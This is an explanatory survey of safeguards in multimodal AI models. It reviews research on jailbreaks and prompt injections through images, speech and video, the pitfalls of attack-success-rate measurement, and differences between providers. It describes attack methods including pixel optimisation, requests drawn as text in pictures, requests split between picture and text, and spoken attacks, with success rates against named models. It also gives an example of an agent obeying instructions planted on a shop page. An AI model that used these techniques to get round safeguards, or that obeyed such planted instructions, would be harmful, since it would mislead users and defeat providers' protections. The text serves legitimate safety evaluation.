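# Safeguards of multimodal AI models: how they differ between providers and whether the differences grow

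## Multimodal models, their safeguards, and what divergence would mean

A multimodal model is a language model that takes images, sound or video as input as well as text. Google's Gemini models and Alibaba's Qwen-Omni models are examples. A model that takes only images and text is usually called a vision-language model. Companies that offer multimodal models (providers) add safeguards, meaning any measures meant to stop a model from giving harmful help or obeying an outsider's instructions. Safeguards can fail, and each added kind of input may give users or third parties another way to get past them. How much providers differ in this respect, and whether the differences grow as more companies release models, depends partly on what one measures.

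### How images, sound and video become input

A language model works on tokens, which are chunks of text from a fixed vocabulary. It turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and computes with the vectors. A picture contains no such tokens, so a second network, the encoder, supplies its vectors. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes one design, in which a vision encoder computes features for small patches of the picture. A "merger" then compresses each two-by-two block of features into one visual token, a vector of the same length as the vectors that stand for words. *A failure of Imagination* (2026) explains that in the older Qwen2.5-VL, the patch vectors go into the language model's context like the vector of any other token, and the model attends to picture and text together.

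A filter that scans typed words cannot scan visual tokens, even if the picture shows a legible sentence. Safety training can also miss content in images. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (Peláez-González, Herrera-Poyatos et al., 2025) uses the term "mismatched generalization" for cases where a model's general training covered some kind of content but its later safety training did not. The coverage of safety training depends on the type of input, so a model that reliably refuses a typed request may not refuse the same request in a photograph.

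A service can transcribe speech and pass the text to a model, in which case a text filter gets everything the model gets. Or it can use an encoder to turn the sound itself into vectors. In the system that the *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* (2026) describes, the recording first becomes a spectrogram, a chart of the energy at each pitch over time, and the encoder then produces one vector for roughly every 160 milliseconds. Direct encoding keeps information that a transcript drops, so a filter that checks only transcripts misses some of what the model gets. *TLive-Omni* (2026) describes a model for live shopping broadcasts that uses direct encoding because a transcript would lose the timing of speech against the picture and cues to who is speaking. In *Audio Token Attention Is Predictable Before the Language Model Runs* (2026), two Qwen models scored 0.05 and 0.09 lower on an emotion benchmark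 with a transcript than with the full audio.

Multimodal models mostly process video as a series of still images. The model in the *Kwai Keye-VL-2.0 Technical Report* (2026) treats each sampled frame as an independent image, preceded by a timestamp in ordinary text. Google's *Video understanding*, the documentation for Gemini, gives a default of one frame per second, at 258 tokens a frame (66 at low resolution), plus 32 tokens for each second of sound. Fast action may lose detail at that rate, according to the documentation. Some recent Gemini models also have an "agentic" mode, in which the model loads only the stretches of video, sound or transcript it needs to answer the question. A filter that samples different frames from those the model samples would not be checking the same images the model receives.

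### Jailbreaks and prompt injections

A jailbreak is an input with which a user gets a model to do something its safeguards should prevent. Suppose a homework service has trained its model to explain methods but never to complete an assignment. A pupil types in a question from a worksheet, and the model declines to answer it. When the pupil uploads a photo of the worksheet instead, the model fills in every answer, because its training covered only typed questions.

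In a prompt injection, the user is the victim. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* (2025) defines it as a third party, neither the user nor the AI, misleading the model with instructions planted in the conversation context. Suppose someone asks an agent, a model that can open web pages and act on them, to compare three vacuum cleaners. One shop's page contains an instruction for AI systems to rank its product first. The agent follows it, and the user gets a bad recommendation.

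The file type does not determine whether an attack is a prompt injection or a jailbreak. A picture can carry a prompt injection if the user received it from someone else, and a user can paste a web page full of instructions as a jailbreak. Definitions of prompt injection also vary. Simon Willison (2024), the programmer who coined the term, says an injection requires an application to join untrusted text to a developer's trusted prompt (quoted in maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions*). By that definition, a user who overrides a developer's prompt has also performed an injection, while OpenAI's definition requires a third party. The third-party definition is more useful for comparing providers because it separates protection against users from protection of users, and a provider could be good at one and poor at the other.

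### Which safeguards survive the release of weights

A commercial service can combine several layers of safeguards. The provider trains the model to refuse certain requests. An input filter, usually a separate program, screens what arrives, and an output filter screens the reply before the user sees it. Monitoring looks for patterns over many conversations, and the provider can warn, restrict or ban an account. *Jailbreaking LLMs & VLMs* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) sorts the research on defences by whether they act on the prompt, the response or the model itself, which leaves out monitoring and action against accounts. Companies do rely on these layers. OpenAI, for example, combines safety training with automated monitoring and system-level protections, according to Digital Watch's *Inside OpenAI's battle to protect AI from prompt injection attacks*.

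Providers also hide the system prompt (the standing instructions at the start of a conversation) from users of the service, and Peláez-González and colleagues note that providers do not let users write the opening of the model's reply. Someone who runs the model on their own machine can insert any text in either place.

Of these layers, only refusal training is stored in a model's weights (its learned parameters), and further training can remove it. A developer may publish a filter alongside an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download, run and alter, but whoever downloads the model decides whether to use the filter. When people run the model themselves, the provider cannot monitor them or ban them for misuse because it does not see their conversations. A company that hosts the same model as a service can still apply every layer. A model's level of safety therefore depends partly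 on how people access it, and a test through a programming interface may involve fewer layers than one through the consumer app.

### Attack success rate

Most studies report the strength of safeguards as an attack success rate (ASR), the share of attack attempts that a judge counts as successful. The judge may be a person, a list of phrases or another language model. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, point out that the name is misleading, because published figures usually count goals (harmful requests) rather than attempts. With *n* harmful requests and up to *K* replies to each, the ASR is the number of requests for which the judge counted at least one reply as successful, divided by *n*.

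A jailbreak's measured success rate can be close to 0% or close to 100% depending on how the replies are judged. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) tested eight attacks with 50 harmful requests on three small open-weight models. The loosest judge counted any reply without a listed refusal phrase as a success. Another judge, a language model, gave refusals zero, rated other replies on how specific and convincing they were, and counted scores above half the maximum as successes. Translating requests into less common languages succeeded in 96.0% of cases by the first judge and 2.7% by the second. The researchers read 50 of the final replies and found that 31 had only translated the request back into English.

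No judge in that study was the strictest on every attack. A trained classifier scored the translation attack at 62.7%, far higher than the language model did, but it scored an attack using nested fiction at 0%, compared with the language model's 37.3%.

For comparisons between providers, a judge that errs unevenly is worse than one that errs a lot. If a judge recognises true successes at rate TPR and wrongly flags harmless replies at rate FPR, a system with true success probability α will on average show

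ASR = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α).

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two systems that both fail half the time but have measured failure rates of 0.46 and 0.60, even though the judge is right about 80% of the replies from each. The figures fit a judge that catches 76% of the first system's failures and wrongly flags 16% of its other replies, compared with 90% and 30% for the second system. The same paper cites earlier work in which two judges often marked a particular safe behaviour of Anthropic's Claude 2.1 as harmful, an error they rarely made with other models. MLCommons, an industry consortium that runs AI benchmarks, reports that the judge in its draft jailbreak benchmark has a "false safe" rate of 17.1% and a "false unsafe" rate of 29.7%, and considers these rates unfit for high-stakes decisions.

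The number of attempts matters as much. If each try succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *K* tries is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*. A 1% chance per try becomes about 60% after 90 tries and 98% after 392. Chouldechova and colleagues criticized a published comparison in which one attack scored 0.89 with 392 replies per request to choose from, while its rival scored 0.31 with only one.

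Repeating a request unchanged can appear to work as an attack. Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 unaltered requests to Llama 2, one of the three models they tested, and it complied with none of them on a single try. After 100 tries at each request, the success rate was 100% according to the phrase-matching judge, 50% according to the language-model judge, and about 42% according to one author's informal reading. Some replies were incoherent, and the researchers do not settle how much of the increase is real harmful help.

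A default refusal, in which the model declines entirely, is easy to score, but many replies are mixed. *MT-JailBench* (2026) describes conversations in which the model refuses the final request after giving useful partial help. A judge that scores every refusal as zero would count such a conversation as safe. Scoring also goes wrong when the requests are not really harmful, because the most overcautious provider then looks the safest. Chouldechova and colleagues found that one widely used set of 160 "harmful" prompts included a question about how to use adult dating apps.

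### Drift, spread and divergence

Drift is a change in one provider's safety level between releases, for better or worse. Spread is how far apart providers' safety levels are at one date. It can be measured as the range (highest minus lowest), the standard deviation, or the ratio of one level to another. Divergence means that the spread grows over time, and convergence means that it shrinks.

These measures can disagree. Take two invented providers, Alder and Birch, which face the same test on two dates with the same judge.

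| | First date | Second date |
|---|---|---|
| Alder, ASR with one attempt | 20% | 5% |
| Birch, ASR with one attempt | 40% | 20% |
| Difference | 20 points | 15 points |
| Standard deviation | 10 points | 7.5 points |
| Ratio, Birch to Alder | 2 | 4 |
| Difference with ten attempts | 10 points | 49 points |

Both providers improved. They converged when measured by the difference or the standard deviation, but diverged when measured by the ratio of successful attacks. The ratio of failed attacks shows convergence, because Alder's resistance rose from 80% to 95% and Birch's from 60% to 80%, which lowered the ratio of Alder to Birch from 1.33 to 1.19. The last row uses the formula for repeated tries, which assumes that every request is equally hard and every try is independent. With ten tries per request, at least one attack would succeed on 89% of requests for Alder and 99% for Birch at the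 first date, and on 40% and 89% at the second, so the difference would also grow.

I don't think any one of these is the correct measure for every purpose.

The difference gives the extra successes per hundred attempts at the weaker provider. The ratio is closer to the effort an attacker notices. On average, a first success takes 5 tries at Alder and 2.5 at Birch on the first date, and 20 and 5 on the second. An attacker who is free to choose will go to Birch on both dates, so for some harms the level of the weakest provider matters more than how much providers differ.

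The measured gap between models also depends on the judge. In the results of Nguyen and colleagues, Vicuna was the most vulnerable of the three models and Llama 2 the least under every judge, but the size of the gap varied. Averaged over the eight attacks, phrase matching gives Vicuna 87% and Llama 2 45%, while the language-model judge gives 47% and 10%. Switching from phrase matching to the language-model judge raises the ratio from 1.9 to 4.7 but reduces the difference from 42 to 37 percentage points. Two surveys conducted a year apart with different judges could therefore report a trend where none exists.

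The set of providers also changes over time. A new provider can widen the range of safeguard strength but can't narrow it, so the range may grow even if no existing provider has changed its safeguards. Evidence of divergence has to separate the arrival of new providers with weak safeguards from a growing gap among the same companies.

Safety levels could diverge if new providers invest less in safeguards, because they have less money and fewer specialists and compete on capability and price. The ASRs of newcomers should then stay high while those of established providers fall. Safety levels could instead converge if defences spread through published research and shared tools, and if business customers demand them. The weaker providers should then improve faster than the leaders.

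## Laboratory attacks through images

Researchers have attacked vision-language models through images in three main ways. They optimise the pixels of a picture, write the forbidden request as text in the picture, or split the request between the picture and the typed prompt so that neither looks harmful alone. The attacks need different kinds of access and exploit different weaknesses, so a provider's model can resist one and fail against another. Most of the early experiments used small open-weight models, and researchers disagree about how far the results apply to commercial services.

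### Optimised pixels

A language model assigns a probability to every possible reply. An attacker who has the model's weights can calculate how that probability depends on each colour value in a picture, then change the values to make a certain kind of reply more likely. Qi, Henderson and colleagues (2023), in *Visual Adversarial Examples Jailbreak Aligned Large Language Models*, state the attack as an optimisation problem. Let *x* be the original picture, *x*′ the altered one, and *y*₁ to *y*ₘ some sentences of the kind the attacker wants. The attacker looks for the *x*′ that minimises

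−Σᵢ log *p*(*y*ᵢ | *x*′), subject to |*x*′ⱼ − *x*ⱼ| ≤ *ε* for every colour value *j*.

The sum is small when the model is likely to write the sentences. The constraint keeps the altered picture close to the original. On the usual colour scale of 0 to 255, an *ε* of 8 lets a value of 100 change to anything from 92 to 108. An attacker who doesn't care what the picture looks like can drop the constraint, and Qi and colleagues tried the attack with and without it.

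Pixels are easier to optimise than words because their values can be changed in small steps. The attacker computes a gradient, which shows how the sum changes with each colour value, and shifts every value slightly to lower it. No token lies halfway between "cat" and "dog", so an attack on text has to swap whole tokens and check whether each swap helped. Qi and colleagues ran a text version of their attack with the same objective, and it took about 12 times as much computation. Images also give the attacker more options. In one of the attacked models, an image takes up the space of 32 tokens. The researchers calculate that this space allows about 10^362,507 different images, compared with 10^128 texts from a vocabulary of 10,000 words.

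The target sentences can be unrelated to what the attacker later asks. Qi and colleagues used 66 derogatory sentences about a gender, a race and humanity in general. The resulting picture made MiniGPT-4, an open research model unrelated to OpenAI's GPT-4, comply with requests on other subjects, including violent crime. The researchers compare the attack to prompt tuning, in which a developer adapts a model to a task by optimising its input without changing its weights. By this analogy, the picture adapts the model to comply with harmful requests in general.

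*Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (Carlini, Nasr and colleagues, 2023) found that models were easier to attack through pictures than through text at the time. Optimised pictures made four open model variants produce a chosen toxic phrase every time. The best text attack tested succeeded 8% of the time on Vicuna, an open chatbot with some safety training. An attack counted as successful if the phrase appeared anywhere in the reply, even in one where Vicuna swore and then explained that it was joking.

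The 8% is weak evidence of how well Vicuna would resist a better attack. Carlini and colleagues built test cases for an older model, GPT-2, where a brute-force search had shown that a successful text existed. The stronger of two text attacks found such a text in 11% of cases, and in 31% when it could use ten times as many tokens. They conjectured that better methods would eventually work on text too. A few months later, *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023) called the discreteness of text "only a temporary roadblock".

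Refusal training does little against an attacker who can compute gradients. In *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024) attacked 30 open-weight models one at a time and succeeded every time. Models built on a safety-trained language model took about as many steps to break as the others. Details of how a model is built may matter more. Carlini and colleagues found that breaking the research model LLaVA took an average change to the image of 0.86, compared with 2.5 to 3.9 for the other variants, although all had broadly similar designs.

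### Requests drawn as text

In a typographic attack, the attacker writes the request as legible words in a picture, and the model reads them. This requires no gradients and no access to the weights. *FigStep* (Gong, Ran and colleagues, 2023) tested the attack on six open-weight models with 500 harmful questions. People judged the replies, and a question counted as a success if any of five attempts produced a prohibited answer. On average, 44.8% of the questions succeeded when typed and 82.5% when shown as pictures.

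The increase varied widely between models. A version of MiniGPT-4 built on Meta's safety-trained Llama 2 Chat went from 23.8% to 82.6%. A version built on an early Vicuna went only from 83.4% to 85.2%, because it hardly ever refused to begin with. CogVLM had the largest increase, from 8.2% to 87.0%, but it often misunderstood typed questions and replied that the image contained no relevant information. Without CogVLM, the averages are 52.1% and 81.6%, which reduces the increase from about 38 points to 29.

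In tests by Gong and colleagues on a subset of 50 questions, the attack worked best with the harmful words in the picture, but most of its success depended on how the typed text framed the task. The full attack succeeded on 92% of questions for LLaVA, 90% for MiniGPT-4 and 82% for CogVLM. When the researchers typed out everything that the attack normally divides between picture and text, the rates were 60%, 30% and 0%. When they drew the plain question in a picture and typed a simple request to answer it, the rates were 0%, 26% and 4%.

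Later models can respond to a picture of a question without any typed text. In *Beyond Words*, Derner and Batistič (2025) sent three models the same harmful requests as typed text and as pictures of that text, in seven languages. They used three samples of 140 requests each, and used GPT-4o to judge whether the replies were harmful. The table gives the average success rate with typed text and then with pictures.

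| | GPT-4.1-mini (OpenAI) | Llama 4 Scout (Meta) | Qwen2-VL (Alibaba) |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1% → 5% | 11% → 4% | 2% → 3% |
| Spanish | 1% → 10% | 2% → 4% | 1% → 2% |
| French | 1% → 13% | 4% → 8% | 1% → 4% |
| German | 2% → 19% | 5% → 5% | 4% → 7% |
| Czech | 1% → 15% | 4% → 19% | 2% → 22% |
| Slovenian | 2% → 21% | 5% → 22% | 9% → 29% |
| Valencian | 1% → 32% | 3% → 6% | 5% → 16% |
| Average of the seven | 1.3% → 16.4% | 4.9% → 9.7% | 3.4% → 11.9% |

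The ranking of the three models reverses when requests are sent as pictures instead of typed text. On average, GPT-4.1-mini resists typed requests best and pictures worst. Whether pictures widen the differences between models depends on the measure used. The gap between the highest and lowest averages grows from 3.6 to 6.7 points, but the ratio between them falls from 3.8 to 1.7. OpenAI's model would have ranked as the safest of the three in a survey that used only typed English, and as the least safe in one that used pictures in German.

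Derner and Batistič attribute the high figures for Slovenian, Czech and Valencian to the smaller amount of training material in those languages. That can't be the whole explanation, since GPT-4.1-mini did worse with pictures in German than in Czech. Software produced the translations, and the researchers checked only some of them, so odd phrasing may have affected the results. Llama 4 Scout and Qwen2-VL also ran on a third-party host, Together.ai, which may not apply the same filters as the developers' own services.

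Combining attacks does not always help the attacker. When Derner and Batistič added a well-known jailbreak text to the system prompt, image attacks became less successful against GPT-4.1-mini in six of the seven languages. They suggest that the added text may sometimes trigger the model's safeguards.

### Requests split between picture and text

In a split request, the harm comes from combining the image and the text. *VLSU*, a benchmark from Apple (Palaskar, Gatys and colleagues, 2026), gives the example of a photograph of a rooftop with the typed remark "I've always wondered what falling feels like". A filter that checks the photograph and the remark separately would pass both. The model receives them together, so it could recognise the suggestion of self-harm if it works out what they mean together.

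Apple's researchers collected 8,187 pairs of real photographs and short texts. People labelled each photograph, each text and each pair as safe, borderline or unsafe, and models then labelled the pairs. The models labelled about 90% of pairs correctly when the photograph and the text were both unsafe. When only the combination was unsafe, accuracy fell to between 20% and 55%, depending on the model. In 34% of the errors on pairs, the model had labelled both the photograph and the text correctly on their own, so the error lay in combining them.

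Asking GPT-4o to assess the photograph, then the text, then the two together raised its F1 score, which reflects both missed cases and false alarms, from 45.8 to 54.4. The same method made almost no difference to Google's Gemini 1.5 and 2.5.

A model can be relatively good at recognising harm and still assist with it. In a simpler version of the labelling test, with borderline pairs counted as safe, people reached an F1 score of 91. OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 came closest among 17 models, at 74.6. The nine open-weight models scored between 51.9 and 65.7. LLaVA-1.5, a small research model, scored 62.7, above GPT-4o's 54.1. Yet Gong and colleagues' attack succeeded on 84% of questions against a LLaVA-1.5 model of the same size.

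Palaskar and colleagues measured refusals on only two models and found that the system prompt had a large effect. Gemini 1.5 refused 90.8% of unsafe pairs when its system prompt stressed harmlessness and 53.9% when it stressed helpfulness. Its refusals of borderline pairs, most of which deserve an answer, fell from 62.4% to 10.4%. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL-32B also refused fewer unsafe pairs when helpfulness was stressed, but more borderline ones. Two providers could therefore seem to differ in safety because their services use different system prompts.

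Attackers can also split a request on purpose. In *Multi-Faceted Attack*, a paper for the 2026 AAAI conference on artificial intelligence, Yang, Wang and colleagues tested an earlier attack of this kind, HIMRD, on eight commercial models. Five people read each reply, and the attack counted as successful if most of them thought the reply fulfilled the harmful request. By this standard, HIMRD never succeeded on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 but succeeded 45% of the time on xAI's Grok-2-Vision. The rates were 0% and 95% when measured with an automatic classifier, Llama Guard 3. For Google's older PaLM model, the success rate was 20% by human judgment and 100% by the classifier, so the gap between PaLM and GPT-4.1 was 20 points with the first method and 100 with the second.

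### Why refusal training on text may not carry over

When developers attach an encoder to an existing language model, they train a connector between the two and sometimes train the language model further. There are two common explanations for why a language model that refuses typed requests may stop refusing after this.

One possible explanation is that visual training weakens refusal. The training examples teach the model to answer questions about pictures, and if few of them contain refusals, the changes to the weights may weaken what the model learned in safety training. The model should then also become worse at refusing typed requests. A direct test would compare the language model's replies to typed requests before and after visual training. Gong and colleagues tested typed requests only on finished vision-language models, so their main comparison cannot show whether compliance with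 these requests rose during training.

They did, however, test MiniGPT-4, in which erosion cannot have happened because its developers trained only the connector, not the language model. The version with Llama 2 Chat still did far worse with pictures than with typed questions. On the seven topics where Llama 2 Chat refused typed questions most reliably, the attack success rate rose from about 5% to 77% with pictures. LLaVA's developers did retrain the language model, so erosion may have contributed to its result, but the comparison does not separate erosion from other causes.

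The other explanation is that pictures produce different internal representations than text does. Safety training teaches the model to refuse when its internal vectors resemble those of a harmful request. If the same request in a picture produces different vectors, they may carry enough of its meaning for the model to answer without triggering a refusal.

To test this, Gong and colleagues wrote harmless questions to match the harmful ones on three topics. They recorded the vector that each of three models computed for each question in its last layer, and plotted the vectors in two dimensions. In LLaVA and MiniGPT-4, harmful and harmless questions formed separate groups when typed but overlapped when shown in pictures. The text that normally accompanies the picture cannot explain the overlap, because the groups stayed separate when the researchers typed the whole attack, including that text.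 In CogVLM, the groups overlapped in every format.

I find this moderately good evidence for the second explanation. It fits the high success rates on LLaVA and MiniGPT-4, and it can explain why a gap arises when the language model's weights are frozen. But the plots compress vectors with thousands of numbers into two dimensions, which can hide differences that the model uses. The experiment also doesn't show that the overlap causes the missing refusals. A stronger test would move the vectors for pictures towards those for harmful text and check whether refusals return.

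Neither explanation implies that the gap is permanent. In Derner and Batistič's English tests, pictures of text raised the success rate by only four points for GPT-4.1-mini and one point for Qwen2-VL, and lowered it by seven points for Llama 4 Scout. Llama 4 Scout also refused 84% of the time with pictures, compared with 74% for typed text. Its refusals in English therefore extend to pictures of text, although those in Slovenian and Czech are much weaker.

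### Do optimised images transfer to closed models?

An attacker cannot compute gradients on a closed model without its weights. The attacker can instead optimise an image on an open-weight model and hope that it also works on the closed one, which researchers call transfer. If transfer worked reliably, attackers could use each new open-weight model to prepare attacks on closed services, and the safeguards of different providers would tend to fail together.

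Schaeffer and colleagues tested more than 40 open-weight vision-language models and largely failed to find images that, when optimised to jailbreak one model, also jailbreak others. There were good reasons to expect such transfer. Altered pictures that fool one image classifier often fool others, and Schaeffer and colleagues recount that in 2023, text strings optimised on open models also jailbroke GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude 2 and Google's Bard.

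Researchers optimised each picture to make harmful replies more likely, first on single models and then on groups of eight at once. Each picture worked on every model in its group, even for requests not used in the optimisation, but on almost no model outside it. Pictures were no more likely to work on a new model that had the same encoder or language model as the attacked one. The researchers used Claude 3 Opus, Anthropic's largest model at the time, to rate how harmful and helpful the replies were.

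Attacks did transfer between near-copies of a model. With one picture, the model it was made for scored about 87.5%, and three models with the same starting weights and overlapping training data scored between 40% and 60%, up from about 15%. Further training weakened the effect. After two more passes through the same data, the attacked model scored about 40%, compared with about 30% without an attack. Pictures optimised on eight close relatives of a target transferred strongly to every target except a model that had gone through an extra stage of training. The researchers state that their failures do not prove that better transfer attacks are impossible.

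Yang and colleagues report an attack that succeeded 52.8% of the time on commercial models, although their figures for the nine models average 52.2%. It combines a text that works against refusal training, a second text that works against filters, and an optimised picture. They also ran earlier attacks on the same models. The table shows success rates, as judged by humans, for some of the models. GPTFuzzer uses only text, and the optimised picture is the attack of Qi and colleagues.

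| | GPTFuzzer | Optimised picture | FigStep | Combined attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 (OpenAI) | 0% | 7.5% | 2.5% | 20% |
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | 0% | 7.5% | 5% | 42.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (Google) | 30% | 5% | 10% | 37.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro (Google) | 77.5% | 25% | 35% | 62.5% |
| Grok-2-Vision (xAI) | 97.5% | 22.5% | 55% | 90% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B (open-weight) | 65% | 85% | 22.5% | 77.5% |
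| MiniGPT-4 (open-weight) | 65% | 85% | 22.5% | 100% |

The two teams mostly measured different things. Schaeffer and colleagues sent plain harmful requests with the picture, so the attack relied on the picture alone. Yang and colleagues used the picture as one of three parts of the attack, and the 52.8% doesn't show how much it contributed. Their targets included commercial services with filters, which they could only query, while Schaeffer and colleagues transferred pictures between open-weight models without such filters. To judge success, Schaeffer and colleagues compared an AI judge's scores with and without optimisation, while Yang and colleagues counted replies that most of five people thought had fulfilled the request.

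Yang and colleagues did test the picture alone, but on six open-weight models. Its average success rate was 59.6%, compared with 17.5% without an attack. They made the picture with the encoder of MiniGPT-4, one of the six, so success on that model is not evidence of transfer. For the other five models, the average rose from 14.5% to 53.5%, but the size of the increase varied widely. The rate rose from 25% to 85% for mPLUG-Owl2, another research model, and from 10% to 17.5% for Meta's Llama 3.2.

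This result conflicts with the findings of Schaeffer and colleagues, most likely because the teams optimised their images against different targets. Yang and colleagues optimised against the encoder alone, and they argue that many models represent images in similar ways. Schaeffer and colleagues optimised against the replies of the whole model, which may tie an image more closely to the weights of one language model. Settling the question would require testing both methods on the same models with the same judge.

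The evidence that pictures alone transfer to closed models is still weak. The optimised picture of Qi and colleagues succeeded between 0% and 25% of the time on the nine commercial models, and Yang and colleagues do not report how often those models complied without any attack. Their paper also reports a 44.3% success rate for a single picture on nine models it was not made for, but the results it cites for this are those of the combined attack. Text and pictures together can clearly get past the safeguards of closed models from 2023 to 2025, but it is unclear whether the picture is necessary.

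The results also suggest that much of the difference between providers has little to do with images. The gap between GPT-4.1 and Grok-2-Vision is largest for GPTFuzzer, which uses no images. GPTFuzzer also did better than the combined attack on Grok-2-Vision and Gemini 2.0 Pro. Models from the same company can differ as much as some models from different companies. With the combined attack, Google's two models in the table are 25 points apart and OpenAI's are 22.5. Nearly all the percentages are multiples of 2.5, which suggests about 40 requests per model, so differences of roughly ten points could be due to chance.

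Absolute success rates also vary a lot between studies. Yang and colleagues measured a 22.5% success rate for FigStep on LLaVA-1.5-13B, while Gong and colleagues, who invented FigStep, reported 88.2% for the same model. Gong and colleagues allowed five attempts, but that explains little of the gap, since one attempt already succeeded on 82% of their smaller set of questions. The two studies used different requests, and the judges in Yang and colleagues' study may have been stricter. The automatic classifier in that study gave 87.5%, close to the original figure.

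### Old research models and current services

A successful attack on an old research model can easily sound like a threat to current products. Mia and Amini (2025), in *JaiLIP*, tested a version of the optimised-pixel attack on MiniGPT-4 and on BLIP-2, a research model from 2023. Their version, also called JaiLIP, penalises the average change to the picture instead of capping the change to each colour value. In June 2026 their university publicised the work in Zimmerman (2026), *FIU researchers reveal how altered images can bypass AI safeguards*, which warns small businesses that an altered picture of a panda could act as a skeleton key to their AI agents.

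Mia and Amini measured a real but narrow effect. They gave the models the openings of texts from a collection that researchers use to study toxic language, and a program scored how toxic the continuations were. BLIP-2 produced toxic text 33.7% of the time with an unaltered picture and 69.2% of the time with the altered one. Toxic language is a much lower bar than useful help with a crime, and a model that writes it a third of the time without any attack has little protection to remove. In a second experiment, GPT-5 judged answers to questions about transport, including how to run a red light without getting a ticket.

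The attack needs the model's weights, so to use it on a closed service, an attacker would have to optimise the picture on another model and rely on it transferring. In experiments by Schaeffer and colleagues, such pictures usually did not transfer. The service may also have filters and stronger refusal training, which could block a picture that does. Yang and colleagues tested the optimised picture from Qi and colleagues on two models, using the same judges, and it succeeded 85% of the time on MiniGPT-4 and 7.5% on GPT-4.1. Using the MiniGPT-4 result as an estimate for GPT-4.1 would therefore overstate the success rate by a factor of about 11.

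The university's warning is more plausible for a business that runs an open-weight model itself. If an attacker knows which model it is and the business has not altered it, the attacker can download the same weights, optimise a picture on them and send it to the business. The attack then does not need to transfer from one model to another. Further training by the business may make such a picture less effective, as it did for Schaeffer and colleagues, and a filter may do the same. But Mia and Amini did not test a recent open-weight model, and BLIP-2 is a poor guide to how one would respond.

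## Laboratory attacks through sound and video

It is simpler to test whether text safeguards carry over to speech than to pictures, because software can read a typed request aloud word for word. In most such tests, models refuse plain spoken requests about as often as typed ones. Distorted recordings, background voices and combinations of sound and video get past safeguards more often, though studies disagree about how often.

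### What a text filter can check

If a model encodes sound directly, a text filter needs a separate transcript. The transcription software may misidentify a distorted word that the model recognizes, and the filter would then check the wrong request.

A filter on the model's written reply avoids this problem. In *JALMBench* (Peng, Liu and colleagues, 2025), such a filter cut the average success rate of plain spoken requests from 21.5% to 0.4%.

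Transcribing speech first loses some capability, but systems that do this can still outperform many audio models. *AHELM* (2025) compared 14 audio models with three systems that transcribe speech and pass the text to GPT-4o. The best of the three ranked sixth of the 17 overall, though all three did badly on tasks without speech, such as identifying music.

Models that encode sound directly vary a lot in how much more often they comply with harmful requests when these are spoken rather than typed. Peng and colleagues found that LLaMA-Omni, a research model, complied with 9.6% of harmful requests when typed and 58.9% when spoken. For Alibaba's Qwen2-Audio, which has a similar encoder, the rates were 6.9% when typed and 7.3% when spoken. In LLaMA-Omni's internal vectors, harmful and harmless requests formed separate groups when typed but a single group when spoken, much as Gong and colleagues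 had found with pictures. In Qwen2-Audio's vectors, the groups stayed separate in both forms.

A third model, GLM-4-Voice, turns speech into discrete tokens similar to those for text, and its rates were 18.7% and 19.5%. The researchers conclude that discrete tokens are the more promising design for safety. The three models support this only weakly, because Qwen2-Audio had an equally small gap between its two rates without using discrete tokens.

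### Typed and spoken requests compared

Peng and colleagues put 246 harmful requests to 12 models and had GPT-4o rate each reply from 1 to 5, counting 4 and 5 as successes. People who checked 180 of the ratings almost always agreed with GPT-4o. On average, 17.0% of typed requests and 21.5% of spoken ones succeeded. Without LLaMA-Omni, which accounts for nearly all of the difference, the averages are about 17.7% and 18.1%, although spoken requests succeeded more often than typed ones on some of the other models and less often on others. The two closed models complied with the fewest spoken requests, at 3.3% for OpenAI's GPT-4o-Audio and 5.7% for Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash.

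Newer models show a similar pattern. *VoxSafeBench* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested eight model variants in English and Chinese, using the language model DeepSeek-V3 as the judge. GPT-4o-Audio and all the open-weight models refused more than 91% of plain harmful requests. Gemini 3 Pro refused 82.5% of those typed in English and 92.1% of those spoken. *Audio Jailbreak* (2025) also reports that models behave much the same with text and speech, and that GPT-4o is somewhat stricter with speech.

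Safeguards for secrets such as account numbers carried over to speech less well. In tests by Wang, Liu and colleagues, Gemini 3 Pro leaked the secret in 23.9% of cases when requests were typed and 77.7% when they were clearly spoken. It went from being by far the safest model with text to the second worst with speech. Across the seven variants that accept both kinds of input, the gap between the highest and lowest leak rates was 58 percentage points with text and 28 with speech, mainly because the safest model with text leaked more with speech.

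Speech can also change how well a jailbreak works. *Now You Hear Me* (2026) compares typed and spoken versions of an attack that hides the request in a story. On one set of requests, speech raised the success rate from 40% to 67% for GPT-4o Realtime and from 84% to 88% for Gemini 2.0 Flash, but lowered it from 77% to 70% for Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Omni. The gap between the most and least vulnerable models fell from 44 points to 22. But with a second attack, the gap grew from 9 points for the baseline version to 23 for the paper's spoken version. These results show no consistent effect of speech on the differences between providers.

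### The *Beyond Text* study

*Beyond Text* (Kumar, Jena and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger gap between text and other inputs. The paper comes from researchers at Enkrypt AI, an AI security vendor, and appeared at a workshop of the machine-learning conference NeurIPS 2025. According to the abstract, models with almost perfect safety on typed requests failed more than 75% of the time when the input was altered, and one image attack succeeded up to 89% of the time on Meta's Llama 4 models.

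The study's 1,900 prompts present each of 190 requests in ten formats: typed text, three kinds of picture and six kinds of recording. Of the requests, 100 concern chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats (CBRN), 60 concern general harms and 30 concern child sexual exploitation. GPT-4.1 judged whether each reply was inappropriate.

The highest success rates were all on CBRN requests. An attack that spreads the key words over several small pictures succeeded on 85% to 89% of these requests against the two Llama 4 models. No image attack succeeded more than 24% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-4o or Z.ai's GLM-4.5V. Even the Llama 4 models complied with at most 40.8% of requests involving general harms. Across all subjects and the four formats it received, Llama 4 Scout replied inappropriately to 305 of 760 prompts (40%).

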